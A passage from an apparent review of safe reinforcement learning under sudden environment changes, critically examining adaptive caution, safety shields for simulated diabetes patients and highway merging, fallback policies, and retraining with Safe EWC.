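Suppose a policy scores each action by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average estimate, and the multiple is 2 in calm periods and 2.25 after a surprise. One action has an average estimate of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and another has an average of 7 with a standard deviation of 0.6. In calm periods the first action scores 6 and the second 5.8, so the policy chooses the first. After a surprise the scores are 5.5 and 5.65, so it chooses the second.

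This gives up the main advantage of a robust method, because only the permanent part of the caution applies immediately after a jump, and the extra caution starts only after the detector has found the jump. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the detector missed 9 of 22 regime switches and took a median of 13 training iterations to detect the others.

Zhang and Zheng give computer-checked proofs that the adaptive part never reduces caution below its permanent level, and that the values converge under repeated updates in a simplified version of the method. Each update after a switch multiplies the part of the error in the values due to the switch by the discount factor, leaving an error that depends on noise and approximation. With a factor of 0.99, the part due to the switch takes 459 updates to fall to 1% of its initial size. Zhang and Zheng acknowledge that these proofs don't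 cover the program they ran. The proofs also don't limit how badly a policy could perform before the values converge.

The experiments provide little support for the adaptive caution. In HalfCheetah, with abrupt changes in gravity, body mass and joint damping, the full method had an average return of 17,862 over five runs, compared with 16,301 over three runs without the adaptive part. This 9% difference is well within the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of over 3,000. The extra caution can also reduce returns. When Zhang and Zheng made it four times as strong, the return after 300 iterations fell from 12,936 to 7,100, though this was a single run. They measured returns but not safety violations.

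Another version of the paper uses the name BAPR for a different method, which identifies what has changed and corrects for it. The simulated cheetah's motors switched between four known settings, in which some commands had the opposite effect. The program identified the current setting correctly 98.55% of the time, with a median delay of three steps, and reversed the affected commands. Over ten runs, the average return was 3,297, compared with 2,287 for a standard learning method and 3,422 for a program that was given the true setting. The method still failed the success criterion that Zhang and Zheng had registered in advance, partly because it beat the standard method in seven of the ten runs rather than the required eight. It also depends on a complete list of possible changes and a known way to undo each one, so it can't correct for a change such as a missing leg.

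### Shields that block dangerous actions

A shield checks each action before the system carries it out, and blocks or replaces any it predicts to be unsafe. It protects against specific harms instead of comparing policies. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) presents a shield for simulated diabetes patients and proves a guarantee for it.

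The shield predicts the patient's glucose over the next two hours for each combination of insulin and food it considers. Glucose below 70 mg/dl counts as dangerously low, but the shield acts against any option with a predicted minimum below 80, which leaves a margin of 10 for prediction errors. If, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the model never overestimates glucose by more than 10 during the two hours, then after a permitted action glucose stays at or above 70 for that period with at least the same probability.

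A jump can invalidate the condition on the model. Suppose the lowest predicted glucose value for a dose is 82, so the shield permits it. If the prediction is at most 10 too high, glucose stays at 72 or more. But if a stomach illness then reduces the patient's need for insulin, the same dose lowers glucose by a further 25. The model still describes the healthy patient, so it predicts 82 and the shield permits the dose, but the true minimum is 57. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that acute stress or a meal the patient didn't announce may invalidate the forecasts.

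Even without a jump, the theorem covers less than it seems to:

- The probability applies to a single two-hour forecast. With a 5% risk in each of twelve independent periods, the chance of at least one dangerous low in a day is 46%.
- The actual shield makes risky actions less likely but doesn't rule them out completely.
- It doesn't check forecasts while glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors there caused too many corrections.

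When glucose is below 60, the shield stops all insulin and gives carbohydrates, whatever the forecast. This rule doesn't depend on the model, so it should still work after many kinds of jump, as long as the glucose sensor still works.

Kwon and colleagues show how much less safe a policy can become when conditions change. For each of nine groups, defined by age, diabetes type and treatment, they trained policies on one simulated patient and tested them on nine others. They compared eight learning algorithms designed to respect safety limits. The goals were to keep glucose in the target range more than 80% of the time and to keep a clinical risk index below 5.

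On the patients they were trained on, seven of the eight algorithms met both goals on average, with 83 to 89% of the time in range. On new patients, all seven missed both goals, with 74 to 78% of the time in range. The eighth algorithm kept both groups in range less than 40% of the time. The test compared different patients rather than a sudden change in one patient, so the results don't show how a patient would fare in the first days of an illness. They do show that meeting a safety limit in training is little evidence that an algorithm will meet it for other patients.

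The shield recovered much of the loss. For type 2 patients with a pump, it raised the time in range from 79% to 93% for one of the stronger algorithms. For those without a pump, the same algorithm gained only 4 percentage points, and patients' glucose levels became more variable. The shield's model adjusts to each patient using recent readings, which helps with a new patient whose body stays the same. After a sudden illness, most of those readings would predate the illness, and the experiments didn't test how fast the model would recover.

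*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, also by Tomashevskiy, measured violations after changes over time. A simulated car merged onto a highway where traffic switched between regimes that differed in density, speed and aggressiveness. A violation was a collision or getting too close to another vehicle. The study compared four versions of a learning program, each with ten random seeds: one with no protection, one with penalties for risky actions during learning, one with a shield, and one with both. Both kinds of protection became stricter when the program forecast a change too large to adapt to safely.

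| Version | Violations in the 1,000 steps after a switch | Violations 3,000 to 5,000 steps after | Worst 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6.9% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Penalties | 5.6% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Shield | 5.1% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Both | 4.4% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

There were fewer violations with protection, but the study doesn't show how quickly any version recovers from a jump. The traffic had a 50% chance of switching at every step, so the 1,000 steps after one switch contained about 500 more. This probably explains why the unprotected program had nearly the same violation rate soon after a switch as much later. Tomashevskiy also tried less frequent switching, down to a 1% chance per step, but even then about ten more switches would follow within 1,000 steps. There were still fewer violations with protection than without it at these lower rates, though the improvement didn't grow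 or shrink steadily with the switching rate.

The figures also seem inconsistent. An average over many 1,000-step stretches can't be higher than the worst stretch, yet the first column exceeds the last for both the penalties and the shield. At least one of these measures must differ from its description. The study doesn't report how well the car completed its task, so some of the improvement could come from overly cautious driving.

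Tomashevskiy sketches a proof that the probability of a violation is at most its usual level plus a constant times the size of the change. The proof assumes the environment depends smoothly on traffic conditions, in the Lipschitz sense. For a large enough jump, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless.

### When the safe policy is no longer safe

The usual response to an alarm is to return to the safe policy. This can never violate SPIN's guarantee, but the operator considers that policy safe based on its performance before the jump.

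Suppose a jump lowers the new policy's return from 8 to 3 and the safe policy's from 5 to −20. An alarm about the new policy is correct, but going back to the safe policy lowers the return by another 23 per episode. The six-legged robot described earlier could have had a similar problem. If an operator had treated its standard gait as the safe policy, the robot would have gone back to that gait after losing a leg, even though it barely worked and a much faster one was available.

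When the alarm goes off, the operator often has no data on how the safe policy performs under the new conditions. Even if the safe policy runs in a random 10% of episodes for comparison, there is only a 27% chance that it has run in any of the three episodes after a jump. A short trial can then be worthwhile if one bad episode is tolerable. With a standard deviation of 2, one episode of each policy is enough to reveal a difference of 23.

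Shields have the same weakness, because they need a fallback for when no action passes the check. In that case, the filter in Tomashevskiy's *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints* carries out a conservative fallback action. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* states the conditions for a similar shield, including accurate predictions, a limit on how much the environment changes within the horizon, and at least one safe action or a workable fallback. A car's fallback might be to brake. This is usually sensible on a dry road, but if the jump is a patch of ice, braking hard could cause a crash.

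A simple fallback rule isn't necessarily safe either. Kwon and colleagues also tested a shield with fixed rules, similar to those that suspend insulin in real pumps. It often made glucose control worse than having no shield. Large corrections for high glucose caused lows, the shield responded with food, and glucose swung back and forth.

### Stopping, human takeover and retraining

An operator who can't rely on the safe policy can stop the system, hand control to a person or retrain. Kwon and colleagues, Tomashevskiy, and Zhang and Zheng did not compare these options, so the choice depends mostly on the task.

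Stopping is the best response if the system has a harmless resting state that the jump hasn't affected. A slow robot in a laboratory can stand still, and a recommender system can show a fixed list of products. But a car in fast traffic can't just stop, and a patient with type 1 diabetes can't go without insulin for long. In the last two cases, stopping only gives the system time for another response.

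Human takeover is attractive after an unprecedented kind of change because a person may know things that the system's sensors don't measure, such as that the patient has a fever or that a road is closed. But someone has to be available and able to act in time. A sleeping patient can't take over, and a driver who has not been paying attention needs time to understand the situation. The person's experience may also come from conditions before the change.

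Of the three, only retraining can produce a policy suited to the new conditions, but learning on the live system is risky. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, using three simulated tasks with abrupt changes. In two of them, a running robot had to stay below a speed limit while it repeatedly lost and regained legs. In the third, a robot arm had to avoid tipping over a coffee mug as its task switched between closing a faucet, pushing a button and closing a drawer.

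The researchers wanted the robots to obey the safety limit and remember old skills, so that they wouldn't have to relearn them when old conditions returned. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is one way to preserve skills. After each task, it identifies the parts of the neural network that mattered most for that task and penalizes later changes to them. The table shows results for the damaged HalfCheetah, averaged over five random seeds. "Forgetting" is the reward lost when an old condition returned, as a share of what the robot had gained by learning that condition, and "safety cost" measures how often the robot exceeded the speed limit.

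| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learning (PPO) | 2,079 | 24% | 7,368 |
| Learning with a safety limit (CPO) | 1,536 | 59% | 496 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 24% | 6,423 |
| PPO with EWC and a penalty for violations | 1,631 | 18% | 393 |

CPO greatly reduced violations but forgot more than any other method. Adding only EWC to standard learning left most of the violations. The combination in the last row, which Coursey and colleagues call Safe EWC, did fairly well on both violations and forgetting. But its safety cost varied by about 450 between seeds, so its advantage over CPO on safety is uncertain.

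The robot arm was a harder test. Standard learning completed 89% of the arm's tasks, with a safety cost of about 112,000. Safe EWC lowered that cost to about 25,000 but completed only 14% of the tasks. CPO completed 85%, but its violations spiked when the task changed from the faucet to the button, and again when the button task returned later. The rule about the mug was the same in both tasks, but learning to avoid the mug in one didn't prevent violations in the next.

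These are measurements, not guarantees. The safety limits applied to averages, so individual violations were allowed. Coursey and colleagues also told the programs when each change happened, whereas a real system would first have to detect the change and would keep using the old policy until it did. Safety is also easier to maintain in the running tasks than in most emergencies, because a damaged robot that runs badly tends to stay below the speed limit.

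Where possible, it is therefore better to stop or hand over control before retraining, and to retrain in a simulator or on data collected under supervision. The retrained policy must then pass a safety test, like any other candidate, but the test cannot use data from before the jump for either the retrained policy or the safe policy. With only a few new episodes of each, the retrained policy must outperform the safe policy by a much larger margin to pass, as the earlier calculation with a ten-episode record showed.
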